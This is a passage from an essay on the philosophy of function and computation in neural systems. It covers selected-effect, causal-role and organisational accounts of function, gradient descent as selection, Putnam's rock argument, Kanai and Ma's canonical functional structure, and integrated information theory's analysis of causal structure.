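The denominator of the linkage is the number of possible pairs among $n$ members. Ten rocks in a pyramid have 45 possible pairs, and 18 of those pairs touch, so the linkage is 18/45, or 0.4. In a newborn rat, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre, but after two weeks only one is still connected. The linkage among these synapses is almost perfect because when one succeeds, all the others fail.

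Garson admits that any threshold, such as 0.5, would be somewhat arbitrary. If groups are instead populations to different degrees, then the heap of rocks has a small degree of function. The choice of group also matters. A rough estimate for a whole region of the hippocampus gives a linkage of only 0.08, so Garson counts only the synapses that compete for the same target. Which synapses compete is a causal question, so at least this choice is not up to the observer.

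### Does gradient descent count as selection?

Most artificial neural networks get their weights from gradient descent, a procedure that makes many small corrections. An engineer first chooses a measure of error, $E$. For each weight $w$, the procedure works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and then changes the weight accordingly:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

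Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and the slope is −2, the weight increases by 0.2.

This satisfies Wright's definition fairly well, because a unit often has its present weights because weights like them reduced the error. But it doesn't satisfy Garson's. In the plain version of the procedure there is one network, nothing in it makes copies, and no weight survives at the expense of another. The slope measures how the error would change if a weight were slightly different, but those alternative weights never existed, so they can't have lost a competition.

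However, Garson himself argued against Millikan that one should not exclude a process that explains everything a function should explain. Gradient descent seems to pass that test. It distinguishes a unit's effect on the error from its effect on the temperature of the chip, and it explains why the unit has its weights. It also accounts for malfunction, since damage can stop a unit from doing what led to those weights. The rocks on the beach don't count against it, because nothing corrects a rock in response to its effects. Gradient descent also differs from Hebb's rule, which in its simple form strengthens a connection whether or not the result is useful. There is therefore a good case for counting gradient descent as a source of functions, but doing so requires a broader definition than Garson's, which he intends for biology and not for artefacts.

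Some kinds of training fit his definition as it stands, because the networks or units that remain have displaced rivals. For example, an engineer might train fifty networks and keep the best, or keep only the hundred most useful units in a network.

The engineer's choice of $E$ doesn't make the resulting functions observer-relative in the sense that matters here. A breeder may choose to breed horses for speed, but it is then a historical fact that the foals have long legs because long legs made their ancestors fast, and an observer can be wrong about this. It is harder to say what a single unit is for. Its weights may be the sum of a million tiny corrections made in response to different examples. Nearly every unit shaped by training has the function of reducing the error, and the training history may contain no simple answer that is more specific.

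### Functions without a history

Cummins can assign functions without knowing the history. In one of his examples, a stone from a ruined building has fallen onto a mosaic, and for centuries the local people have told the time by its shadow. The stone's function is to cast the shadow, although that isn't why it is there. Likewise, the neuron in the hunting animal has one causal-role function in memory and another in timing, whichever came first.

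Craver's *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy* (2001) combines this account with an account of mechanisms. On his version, a part's role includes its place in the mechanism's organisation: where it is, what it does, when it does it, and which larger mechanism it belongs to. In *Functions and Mechanisms* (2013), he defends a perspectival view of functions. A researcher's interests determine which capacity she wants to explain, but whether a neuron contributes to that capacity is a matter of fact. If she silences the neuron and the animal judges time as well as before, her interest in timing doesn't give the neuron a role in it.

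This is close to Searle's position, since both make functions depend partly on somebody's concerns. But people can have an interest in explaining something without valuing it. In myasthenia gravis, for example, the immune system attacks the receptors through which nerves activate muscles. A doctor may want to explain how this paralyses the patient without thinking that paralysis is good.

The same disease is a problem for the account. Under it, researchers interested in the paralysis seem entitled to say that causing it is one of the receptor's functions. A perspectivalist can accept this, and even consider it harmless, but then needs something besides causal roles to explain why the patient is ill.

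Neuroscientists often arrange mechanisms in levels, with synapses inside neurons and neurons inside circuits. In *Mechanism Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, Dewhurst and Isaac (2020) argue that if functions depend on a perspective, these levels do too, because functions help to determine what belongs to a mechanism. Their example is ephaptic coupling, in which neurons influence one another through the electric fields around them. The mechanism for this cuts across the more familiar one for synaptic firing. A perspectivalist can still hold that the electrical influences are real, but she can't treat one hierarchy of mechanisms as independent of perspective.

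### A system that keeps itself going

In their organisational account of 2009, Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno tried to define function without referring to an observer or to the past. A part has a function, roughly, if it helps to maintain the organisation of a system that in turn produces and maintains the part. The heart, for example, pumps blood around the body that feeds and repairs it. The system must also have different parts that contribute in different ways, which rules out a candle flame, even though the flame keeps itself burning by melting and drawing up wax.

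The organisational account starts from much the same circular organisation that led Maturana and Varela to call living systems purposeless, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It competes with the view, promoted in The Brains Blog's *Teleological Functions* (2021), that functions are contributions to goals. Searle would ask who says that survival is a goal. The organisational answer is that a living thing would not exist without its own activity, so what its parts must do is a condition of its existence, not a preference of ours. It is harder to show that this makes a failing heart *bad*, for the reason Searle gave.

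The hunting animal's neuron has both functions on this account if memory and timing both help the animal to feed itself. Three changes to the case separate the accounts more clearly:

| Change to the case | Selected effect | Causal role | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing doesn't help the animal to survive | Memory only | Both, given an interest in both | Memory only |
| An injury silences the neuron | Memory, which it fails to perform | Neither | Neither, unless other neurons of its type set the standard |
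| By pure chance, molecules form an exact copy of the animal | Neither | Both | Both, once the copy's body is maintaining the neuron |

The copy is the hardest case for anyone who relies on history to assign functions. Its neuron would hold memories as well as the original does, yet on the selected-effect account it would not be *for* anything until selection had acted on it. New parts and new uses in real brains also lack a history of selection for a while, so the problem remains even if the theory is limited to real organisms, which all have histories.

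The organisational account has trouble explaining the function of reproductive organs. A Pacific salmon dies after it spawns, so its reproductive organs do little to maintain it. Defenders can reply that parents and offspring belong to one continuing system, but then they have moved the system's boundary to get the right answer. The account also requires more than a loop of activity. Units A and B kept each other active, but neither produced or repaired the other. Similarly, the units of an ordinary artificial network do nothing to maintain the computer it runs on, unless we count the customers who pay for the electricity as part of the system.

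These accounts can be used for different purposes. Garson argues in *How to be a function pluralist* that a single discipline uses several concepts of function, and he rejects the proposal that evolutionary biologists should have one theory of function and neuroscientists another. A neuroscientist could therefore say that the neuron contributes to timing but is for memory, using a different concept of function in each claim.

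### Inferring an objective from a network's activity

A neural circuit's past is usually unknown, but its activity is much easier to record. Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, therefore ask whether one can infer from a network's activity the objective that the activity best serves. They borrow the method from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goal from its actions. For example, someone who watches a rat run through a maze might work out where the food is.

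In their model, every neuron either spikes or stays silent, and a reward $r$ measures how desirable each state of the network is. The neurons respond so as to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$L = \langle r(\sigma,x)\rangle - \lambda\sum_i I(\sigma_i;\,\sigma_{/i},x)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the pattern of spikes and silences, $x$ is the external input, and the angle brackets mean an average over time. The second term is a penalty, where $I$ measures how much a neuron's response $\sigma_i$ depends on the input and on the other neurons, $\sigma_{/i}$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that dependence is penalized. "Reward" means how useful a state is, and the network need not receive any reward signal.

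If the network has no external input, there is a formula for the reward. Apart from two constants that don't matter, it is

$$r(\sigma) = \sum_i \log\frac{p(\sigma_i \mid \sigma_{/i})}{p(\sigma_i)}$$

A state scores highly if each neuron's response is much more likely given the others' activity than it is in general. For example, two neurons might both be active 40 per cent of the time and both silent 40 per cent of the time, with each active alone for 10 per cent. Each is then active half the time, but the two match 80 per cent of the time. States in which they match score $2\log(0.8/0.5)$, or about 0.94, and states in which they differ score $2\log(0.2/0.5)$, or about −1.83, so the inferred objective is for the neurons to match.

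No such formula exists when the network has an external input, so Chalk and colleagues search for the reward that makes the observed responses most probable. They tried this on a simulated network of eight neurons that they had optimised to fire exactly two spikes for one input and six for the other. The inferred reward revealed this goal, which was hard to guess from the neurons' individual responses. In another simulation, seven neurons received an image of seven pixels, and their responses varied smoothly with the number of active pixels. The inferred reward showed that the network was encoding a sharp distinction between images with at least four active pixels and images with fewer.

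These networks had an objective because the researchers gave them one. The formula would also yield a reward for two neurons connected at random, as long as they updated as the model assumes. Finding a reward is therefore no evidence that anything has optimised the network. A better test is to change the inputs or remove a cell and see whether the network adapts as the inferred reward predicts. Chalk and colleagues ran such tests only in simulations, and note that real networks may adapt only partially.

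The method also depends on several assumptions:

- **Inputs.** The researcher has to decide what belongs to the network and what counts as external input, and needs to know how the input changes over time. The next state may depend only on the present one, unless she includes earlier activity in the definition of a state.
- **Optimality.** The neurons must already be doing as well as they can, and all of them must serve the same reward. If the network is only roughly optimal, the result can be misleading.
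- **The form of the reward.** A network of $n$ neurons has $2^n$ states, so for a large network the researcher has to assume what kind of reward to look for.

The last assumption made a difference in a simulated ring of twelve neurons, where the true reward went to states with exactly four adjacent neurons active. Chalk and colleagues inferred the reward under three assumptions about its form, and all three results fitted the true reward reasonably well. But only two of them predicted how the network would respond to a higher penalty on information. The one that failed assumed that the reward depended only on the total number of active neurons.

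For the hunting animal's circuit, the method might find a single reward that covers both memory and timing. Because it uses only present activity, it could not identify which of them explains why the neuron is there. The inferred reward also depends on what the researcher treats as a constraint. The model's only explicit penalty is on information, but real spikes also use energy. If a circuit stays quiet to save energy, the inferred reward will be lower for states with many spikes, and quietness will look like part of the circuit's goal. A researcher who included energy use among the constraints could explain the same recordings without attributing that goal to the circuit.

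## Can functional states be defined without an observer's labels?

We can describe a network without mentioning purposes by listing its states and which state follows which. The table of the three-unit loop's seven steps is such a list. But someone had to assign the 1s and 0s in it. If the loop were made of nerve cells, their voltages would vary continuously, and an observer would have to decide which voltages count as a 1. Some philosophers think the observer has so much freedom in this decision that the description tells us almost nothing about the system.

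### A rock that runs the loop

A finite automaton, such as the three-unit loop, is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule that gives its next state from its present state and any input. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system, meaning one that outside influences reach, implements every finite automaton. Putnam had helped found functionalism, but Kanai and Ma recount that he came to think functional descriptions are unstable when they depend on an outside interpretation.

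His argument works for a rock lying in the sun. Outside influences keep changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If we label its states at successive seconds $r_0, r_1, r_2$ and so on, we can count $r_0$ and $r_7$ as (1,0,0), $r_1$ and $r_8$ as (0,1,1), and continue through the loop's cycle. Whenever the rock is in a state that counts as (1,0,0), it then moves to one that counts as (0,1,1), just as the loop does. Under a different labelling, the same rock implements a different automaton. If implementing the right automaton were enough for having a mind, the rock would have a mind.

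Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1992 for a different reason. Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, quotes his claim that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". Syntax here means the types of symbol a computation works on, such as 0 and 1, regardless of what they stand for. Putnam objects that there are too many ways to match the rock's physical states to computational states, but Searle's objection would hold even if there were only one, because he thinks nothing is a 0 until somebody treats it as one.

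In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) develops this idea further by separating two processes that he thinks people confuse. In discretization, which happens in the machine itself, a physical system settles into stable states, as when a transistor holds at 5 volts. In alphabetization, a person he calls the mapmaker assigns those states to a finite set of symbols.

A chip's voltage can rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts without changing the computation, because the mapmaker (whoever assigns symbols to the chip's physical states) counts both voltages as the same symbol. Lerchner concludes that the dynamics of the computation depend on the mapmaker's rules and not on the chip's physics. He also thinks a mapmaker must already have experiences, since symbols stand for concepts and concepts come from experience. On his view, computation therefore presupposes consciousness and cannot produce it.

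He gives the example of a device that steps through a fixed sequence of voltages. With one key for decoding the voltages, the sequence is a melody, and with others it is the same melody backwards or a stream of stock prices. If the symbols have a different granularity, it is noise. He thinks nothing about the voltages favours any of these readings over the others.

### What the rock would have done

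The philosopher David Chalmers replied to Putnam that a system implements an automaton only if it would also make the right transitions from states it never enters. The rock fails this test because its key covers only the states it passed through. If a cloud had blocked the sun after three seconds, the rock would have entered a state that isn't in the key. The loop's rule, by contrast, covers even the silent state, which the active loop never enters.

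Chalmers noticed that this requirement is still too weak. Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, summarises the problem with a clock that counts upwards without repeating and a dial that stays where it is set. For the loop, the dial needs eight positions, one for each possible starting state. At any moment, the clock and dial together count as the state the loop would have reached if it had started in the state shown on the dial and run for the number of ticks on the clock. If the dial is set to (1,0,0), the pair counts as (1,1,1) after three ticks. If it had been set to (0,1,1), the pair would have counted as (1,1,0). So the clock and dial make the right transitions from every possible starting state, although nothing in them resembles the loop.

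Chalmers therefore required an automaton's state to have parts, each of which depends on physical variables in its own region of space. The loop meets this requirement because A, B and C are separate units, but the clock and dial do not, because all three values depend on the same clock and dial.

Some false implementations pass even this test. A kitchen scale might have one spot for a 1-gram weight and another for a 2-gram weight. Depending on which weights are present, the pointer shows 0, 1, 2 or 3 grams. If readings of 1 and 2 grams count as "1" and the others as "0", the scale computes XOR. If only 3 grams counts as "1", it computes AND. Mallah describes a longer row of weights, each twice as heavy as the one before, with a key for reading from the pointer whether a binary number is prime.

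Here the key does the computing, much as the complicated alignment maps did when they matched an algorithm to untrained language models. To exclude such cases, Mallah proposes that, roughly, the state standing for a result must not reveal more about the earlier values than the result itself does. A pointer at 2 grams reveals which weight is on the scale, whereas an XOR result of 1 reveals only that one of the two weights is there. By this rule, then, the scale doesn't compute XOR. Unit C of the loop does, because an active C shows only that A and B differed. Mallah has to add exceptions because the rule alone would also exclude some genuine computations.

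### A gate that is both AND and OR

Even a strict definition of implementation can let one device implement several automata. Shagrir thinks that Putnam and Searle may have used too liberal a definition, but he argues that under stricter ones, very simple devices still implement very different automata at the same time. Consider a gate with two inputs, each of which can have a low, middle or high voltage. Its output voltage is:

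| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | Middle | Middle |
| **Middle** | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| **High** | Middle | Middle | High |

If only high voltages count as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If middle voltages also count as 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it is an OR gate. Chalmers's requirement doesn't help us choose between these descriptions, because both are correct for all nine combinations of input voltages.

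The gate's connections might help determine how to group its voltages. If its output drives a motor that starts only at a high voltage, a middle voltage has the same effect on the motor as a low one, which is a reason to group them together. If the motor starts at a middle voltage, there is a similar reason to group middle with high. These effects are facts about the circuit that don't depend on anyone's interpretation. But an engineer could connect both motors to the same gate, and then there would be a reason for each grouping.

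The gate can be described as AND or as OR, but this doesn't make its function observer-relative. Mallah gives the example of two people who describe the same object, one as round and the other as rubber. Both are right, and neither property depends on them. Similarly, the gate implements both AND and OR, whichever one an observer chooses to mention.

Shagrir gives the observer a larger role. He thinks that being a computer is a matter of perspective, and that what a system's states represent helps determine which computation it performs. But he rejects Searle's conclusion that natural science cannot study computation. Unlike the states of a desktop computer, the states of a brain may represent things without anyone deciding what they represent.

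### Deriving the states from possible futures

Putnam starts with an automaton and looks for a key that matches it to a physical system. Kanai and Ma instead start with the system, choose its inputs and outputs, and let its possible behaviour determine which states it has. The result is the system's canonical functional structure.

Kanai and Ma explain the idea with a lift controller that can store the same request in either of two memory registers, so it has two internal states where a user would expect one. They count the two as a single functional state if no sequence of button presses, alarms and delays could make them lead to different outputs.

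To make this exact, they describe a system as a machine

$$S = (X, x_0, \delta, o)$$

where $X$ is the set of internal states and $x_0$ is the starting state. The function $\delta$ gives the next state from the present state and an input, and $o$ gives the output of each state. The future behaviour of a state $x$ is the list of outputs that would follow every possible finite sequence of inputs:

$$b_x(w) = o(\delta^*(x,w))$$

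Here $w$ is a sequence of inputs, and $\delta^*(x,w)$ is the state the machine reaches from $x$ after receiving all of $w$. The sequence can be empty, in which case the output is the present one.

The construction then has three steps:

1. Discard any state that the machine cannot reach from $x_0$.
2. Merge two states, $x$ and $y$, if $b_x(w) = b_y(w)$ for every sequence $w$.
3. Let the merged states inherit the machine's outputs and transitions.

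The last step works because each input takes a merged state to exactly one merged state. Two states are merged when they have the same future behaviour, and giving both the same input leads to states that also have the same future behaviour. In Kanai and Ma's example, a machine reports whether it has received an even or an odd number of 1s. Its four internal states, two for each answer, merge into two.

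Kanai and Ma then prove that the canonical structure is unique. If two machines accept the same inputs and give the same output after every sequence of inputs, their canonical structures are the same except for the names of the states. This holds because each merged state corresponds to the behaviour that remains possible after some sequence of inputs, and we can work out all of these remaining behaviours from the machine's overall behaviour, without knowing how it works inside. The mathematics is close to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classical result about automata. They claim novelty for the proposal that functionalist theories of consciousness should be about this structure.

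### Two, four or seven states

Suppose that an outside signal clamps A in the three-unit loop. The signal's values are the inputs, and the machine's internal state consists of the activations of B and C. Since B copies A and C takes the XOR of A and B, the transitions are:

| Present state (B, C) | Next state if A is 0 | Next state if A is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
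| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

If the observer reads only B, the first two rows merge, because both have an output of 0 and each input takes them to the same next state. The last two rows merge for the same reason. This leaves two states, one for when A's last value was 0 and one for when it was 1. C's activation makes no difference, because C affects nothing that the observer reads.

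If she reads C instead, no rows merge, so there are four states. She can tell from the present output whether C is active. She can tell from the next output whether B was active, because the same input makes C do opposite things depending on whether B is active or silent.

The free-running loop receives no outside signal, so its only input is the passing of a step. If the loop starts in an active state and the observer reads C, there are seven functional states, because C's pattern, 0111001, gives a different sequence from each of its seven starting points. The silent state (0,0,0) doesn't count, because the active loop never reaches it.

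None of these numbers depends on what an observer calls the states. If she swaps the labels 0 and 1 for C's activations, C signals a change in A with a 0 instead of a 1, but there are still four states, and the same inputs still lead from one to another. Calling C a change detector, an alarm or a melody doesn't change the numbers either.

But the number of states does depend on the interface, as Kanai and Ma accept. One observer finds seven states in the loop. Another, who reads only whether at least one unit is active, finds a single state in the same loop, because the answer is always yes.

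An observer can also regain some of Putnam's freedom by choosing the interface. If the clock that counts upwards forever outputs 1 whenever the count leaves a remainder of 1, 2, 3 or 6 after division by seven, and 0 otherwise, it produces 0111001 repeatedly. Its infinitely many internal states merge into seven, and by the theorem its structure is the same as that of the free-running loop. Kanai and Ma's construction removes arbitrary labels from the internal states, but it takes the output function $o$ as given, and in this case $o$ contains the arbitrary key.

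Matching a clock to the loop by relabeling the clock's states is harder when the loop has inputs. If clamping A at 0 is a permitted input, it soon silences the loop, and an ordinary clock does nothing comparable. The observer would have to find ways of disturbing the clock that, in every sequence, have the right effect on its later outputs. She can't create that effect by relabeling the clock's states.

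### Which choices can be wrong?

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (June 2026), Ma and Kanai distinguish three parts of describing a system, which they call tiers, and argue that critics of computation conflate them.

Defining a functional state involves three tiers of choices. The first is the choice of labels, such as whether to call a voltage a 1 or a musical note. Ma and Kanai agree with Searle and Lerchner that this choice is arbitrary. The second tier covers the system's boundary, the variables and states used to describe it, and the interventions to consider. A neuroscientist might study one population of cells or a whole brain area, record firing rates or membrane voltages, and stimulate the cells with light or rely on natural disturbances. A theory guides these choices, and experiments can count against them. The third tier is the grain, or level of detail. Ma and Kanai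 hold that once the other choices are made, the system's own responses determine the grain, and they give the canonical functional structure as an example. Other researchers use numerical measures to select the grain.

Their case depends on distinguishing labels from the choices of boundary, states and interventions. A label, they write, "cannot be empirically wrong about the system, only differently named," but a choice of states or interventions can be wrong because it leads to predictions that may fail.

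The three-level gate is a good test of whether functional states depend on an observer's labels. Suppose an observer counts middle voltages as 1 and both low and high voltages as 0. When both inputs are 0, the output will sometimes be 0, because two low voltages give a low one, and sometimes 1, because a low and a high voltage give a middle one. Her grouping doesn't make the gate a logic gate of any kind, and she can't change that by interpreting it differently. If she had only swapped the names of two groups that did work, no experiment could have contradicted her.

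Lerchner disagrees, arguing that once anyone identifies a physical state as a "readout" or a "hidden state", a mapmaker has already alphabetized it. He makes the same objection to the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who defines computation by the states that a mechanism itself processes in the same way, regardless of what they represent. Lerchner replies that a mechanism may have stable states, but a mapmaker outside it still groups them into a finite alphabet. Ma and Kanai expect a defender of his view to add that choosing a set of interventions is just choosing an alphabet of permitted disturbances.

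Ma and Kanai seem right on this point. If the next transistor responds to 2.0 and 2.1 volts in the same way, the difference has no further effect in that part of the circuit, regardless of who observes it. The example therefore doesn't show that only a mapmaker can treat the two voltages as the same. Lerchner accepts that physical systems settle into stable states by themselves, and this may be the only physical premise Ma and Kanai need.

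His melody example also combines different operations. Turning notes into stock prices only changes their names, whereas changing the granularity merges or splits states. Even playing the melody backwards may require more than new names. If the device steps through voltages 3, 2, 1, 2 to play E, D, C, D, the backward melody is D, C, D, E. Voltage 2 would then have to mean C the first time and E the second, so the key would have to depend on time, like the key for the rock.

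However, more than one choice can remain after the wrong ones are ruled out. The AND and OR groupings of the gate both make correct predictions, as do all three ways of counting the loop's states, and no experiment on the loop could show that clamping A is wrong. Ma and Kanai admit that data need not determine a unique partition, and they don't claim that a system selects its own boundary or interventions. They say the grain is observer-independent only given these choices. Their account is a good answer to the claim that every functional description is only a label, but it doesn't explain why one correct description should matter more than another.

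They suggest that theories of consciousness can help to choose, because the theories make different predictions about which parts of the brain matter. Their example is two theories that disagree about whether the back of the cortex or the prefrontal cortex supports conscious experience. Both accept the anatomy, so researchers can test their predictions on the same brains. This may work for brain areas, but Ma and Kanai say the data constrain finer choices less well, such as whether to describe single neurons or whole populations.

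### The lookup table

A different limitation comes from the uniqueness theorem. If only the whole system's inputs and outputs determine the structure, the structure cannot depend on how the system produces those outputs. Kanai and Ma acknowledge in another June 2026 paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, that their construction therefore ignores internal mechanisms.

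In principle, a lookup table could replace the clamped loop by listing every possible sequence of values for A and the resulting activation of C. If B and C both start silent, the entry for 0, 0, 1 is 1, because A has just changed. A table for every sequence of up to ten steps would have 2,047 entries, including one for the empty sequence, and a complete table would be infinite. But a device that recorded the inputs so far and looked up the answer in the complete table would have the same canonical structure as the loop, with the same four states, even if nothing in the table corresponded to B.

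Kanai and Ma had already accepted this in May. They wrote that anyone who thinks consciousness depends only on the canonical structure cannot rule out consciousness in a complete lookup table just because it is a table. They did not say that such a table would be conscious. In June, they treated the same result as a reason to enrich the structure.

The enriched version includes interventions on a system's internal parts and readings of those parts, separately and together. Kanai and Ma illustrate it with two variables, $x$ and $y$, an input $u$, and an output equal to $x$:

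$$x_{t+1} = y_t \qquad y_{t+1} = x_t\ \mathrm{XOR}\ u_t$$

They compare a circuit that stores $x$ and $y$ in two registers with a complete table of outputs. Without internal interventions, the circuit and the table have the same canonical structure. But if an engineer sets the register for $x$ to 1, the circuit's later states change as the equations predict. The table has no part she could set to get the same effects. If someone built it with a component that played the role of $x$, it would no longer be just a table of outputs. A device that replays one recorded sequence of outputs fails even the original test, because its outputs don't depend on the input.

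Internal readings can also increase the number of states in the loop. When A is clamped, there are two states if the observer reads only B and four if she also reads C.

The enriched structure includes only "admissible" interventions and readings, which must belong to the system's own physical organisation and not to an observer's code. Kanai and Ma also set conditions for grouping physical states. Physical processes must carry the system from one group to another, and interventions must have systematic effects on the groups. Only what the groups do may distinguish them, so renaming them changes nothing. The present group, the intervention and the input must together determine the next group.

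These conditions exclude Putnam's key for the rock, because intervening on the rock would not have the effects the key requires. If the voltages on the input wires count as part of the gate's state, the conditions also exclude the grouping that puts low and high voltages together. But the conditions allow both the AND and OR groupings.

Kanai and Ma could avoid choosing between AND and OR by using the finest grouping that the admissible interventions and readings can distinguish. For the gate, this grouping would presumably have three levels, and AND and OR would both be coarser descriptions of it. But how fine the grouping is depends on which readings are admissible. If readings from a voltmeter that can tell 2.0 volts from 2.1 are admissible, those two voltages are different states, even if the next transistor responds identically to both.

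## Is a description of structure independent of the observer?

The three-unit loop's function seemed to change with the choice of inputs and outputs, but its wiring and response rules stayed the same. Perhaps functions depend on an observer's choices while causal structure belongs to the network itself. If so, a researcher could describe a network independently of anyone's interests by describing only its causal structure.

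Integrated information theory (IIT) is the most developed attempt to describe a network in this way. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed it as a theory of consciousness, in which an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects inside a network. The method for finding that structure also gives each part of the network a role defined without reference to anything outside the network. We can assess this method without accepting the theory.

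### Causes and effects inside the network

Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, first build a table of transitions for a set of units. They put the set into every possible state, including states it never enters by itself, and record how likely each next state is, while holding any units outside the set at their actual values as background conditions. Then they take a part of the set in its present state and work out which past states could have led to it and which future states it makes more likely.

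A part's role depends on its present activation as well as its wiring. For example, suppose an AND gate receives connections from three units. If the gate is on, all three units must have been on one step earlier. If it is off, they could have been in any of the other seven combinations of on and off.

At step 2 of the three-unit loop, A and C are active and B is silent. The method gives these results:

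| Unit | What its activation implies about the previous step | What it implies about the next step |
|---|---|---|
| A is active | C was active | B will be active |
| B is silent | A was silent | Nothing |
| C is active | A and B differed | A will be active |

B has no effect in this table, even though it drives C, because the method isolates B's contribution by treating A as noise, equally likely to be 0 or 1. C's next activation is then also equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever B is doing. Oizumi and colleagues count a part only if it has both a cause and an effect within the system, so B alone does not count. A and B together have an effect on C that neither has alone, but the pair does not count either because it has no joint cause. A's activation came from C, and B's came separately from A.

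The person who clamped A saw B as the memory that made change detection possible. The method gives B no role of its own because it averages over A's possible activations. If we instead hold A at its actual value and flip B, C's next activation changes. Both calculations use the same wiring and response rules, so even a description from within requires a decision about what counts as a part's effect.

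The 2023 version of the theory measures these effects with a formula. For an effect $e$ of the present state $s$, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, define the intrinsic information as

$$ii(s,e) = p(e\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p(e\mid s)}{p(e)}$$

Here $p(e\mid s)$ is the probability of the effect when something puts the system in state $s$, and $p(e)$ is its average probability when every possible state is equally likely. If C is active, A is certain to be active next, compared with an average probability of one half, so the result is $1 \times \log_2 2$, or 1. The state of the whole loop determines which of eight possible states comes next, so the result is $1 \times \log_2 8$, or 3.

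Albantakis and colleagues deliberately weight all states equally. A recording would show how often each state actually occurs, but they think those frequencies belong to an outside observer's view. They argue that what matters for the system itself is what each of its possible states would do.

### A segment detector seen from within

The last example in the 2014 paper is a small visual system of ten units, A to J, with excitatory and inhibitory connections. A, B and C receive signals from three pixels in a row and feedback from units further in. D switches on when the two left-hand pixels have both been bright for a while. F responds to a pair of neighbouring bright pixels on either side, and J responds to a single bright dot in any position.

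A neuroscientist who varied the pixels while recording D would call it a detector of line segments on the left. Oizumi and colleagues instead describe D's function from the system's own perspective, without reference to pixels. When D is on, this limits the states some of its neighbours could have been in one step earlier. The most likely past states are those in which A and B were both on, and J also matters because of the feedback. D's state also limits what A will do next.

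The two descriptions of D fit together well, because A and B are normally on when the two left-hand pixels are bright. The two descriptions of A differ. An outside observer would say that A responds to a pixel, but from within, A's role involves only units further into the system, because the pixel lies outside the boundary.

A two-unit system in the same paper makes the omission clearer. One unit detects light, and the other records that the light was on and makes the detector more sensitive at the next step. If an engineer replaces the light sensor with a temperature sensor, the two units affect each other exactly as before. The description from within is therefore the same for a light detector and a temperature detector.

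Oizumi and colleagues accept that evolution and learning have shaped the mechanisms of real brains to fit the environment, so the parts' roles relate indirectly to things outside the brain. But their method replaces the claim that D detects segments with one about D's neighbours, and doesn't determine whether the original claim is true. Checking that claim requires including the pixels in the analysis again, and with them an interface that crosses the system's boundary.

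### Three ways to count eight coins

Different networks can share a function. Albantakis and colleagues describe three circuits that could each run a tollbooth, opening the gate on the eighth coin. Each circuit has three binary units and therefore eight internal states. A coin moves the circuit to the next state in the cycle, and without a coin it stays in its current state. The circuits have the same inputs and outputs and the same global transition diagram, which shows only how the eight states follow one another.

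But the units inside affect one another differently. Albantakis and colleagues analysed each circuit after one coin, when only its first unit is on. They looked for "distinctions", units or groups of units that have a cause and an effect of their own, and "relations", overlaps between those causes and effects. Their total strength, $\Phi$, was 21.01 for one circuit and 3.64 for another. In the remaining circuit, unit A affects B and C but they don't affect A, so by the theory's standards the circuit breaks up into three single units rather than forming one system.

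Two counters invented for illustration show how the same diagram can hide different wiring:

| Coins so far | Ordinary counter (A, B, C) | Shift counter (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 6 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

On the eighth coin, both counters return to 0, 0, 0 and open the gate. In the ordinary counter, A flips with every coin, whatever B and C are doing. In the shift counter, B copies A, C copies B, and A's next activation depends on all three. If an engineer flips C between coins, A's next activation always changes in the shift counter but never in the ordinary one.

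Someone who only inserts coins and watches the gate can't tell the counters apart. The counters also have the same canonical functional structure, unless that structure includes internal interventions. So a description of causal structure can capture real differences that a description of function misses, but only if the observer treats A, B and C as the units.

### The choice of units

Suppose an observer describes the shift counter with three other variables, P, Q and R, which are the binary digits of the number of coins so far. P is 1 when that number is odd, so it changes with every coin, whatever Q and R are. In these variables, the shift counter is an ordinary counter, and its wiring diagram has no connection from Q or R to P. Another observer might treat the whole device as one unit with eight states, which leaves no internal wiring to describe. Both observers can correctly predict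 what each coin will do.

There is still a good reason to prefer A, B and C. An engineer can change any of them by touching one component. When two coins have gone in, changing P without changing Q or R requires her to change all three components at once, taking the counter from 0, 1, 0 to 1, 0, 1. Albantakis and colleagues require units that someone can observe and manipulate independently, and P doesn't meet this requirement as well as A does.

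This reason concerns how the device responds to physical interference, which doesn't depend on labels. But it works best for a device with a few separate components. A nerve cell has thousands of synapses and many kinds of ion channel, and an experimenter can interfere with the cell, one branch of it, or a single channel. Ideally, IIT would start from the smallest units that anything can manipulate. Albantakis and colleagues concede that in practice a model won't reach that level and will instead include whatever is relevant to what researchers want to explain and predict.

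### Taking the maximum

IIT does not leave the boundary to the observer. It calculates a number, $\varphi_s$, for every set of units that might form a system:

1. Treat all units outside the set as background conditions.
2. Find the past state and the next state that the set's present state selects most strongly.
3. Divide the set into parts, replace the connections between the parts with noise, and measure how much weaker the selection becomes. The noise may replace a part's incoming connections, its outgoing connections, or both.
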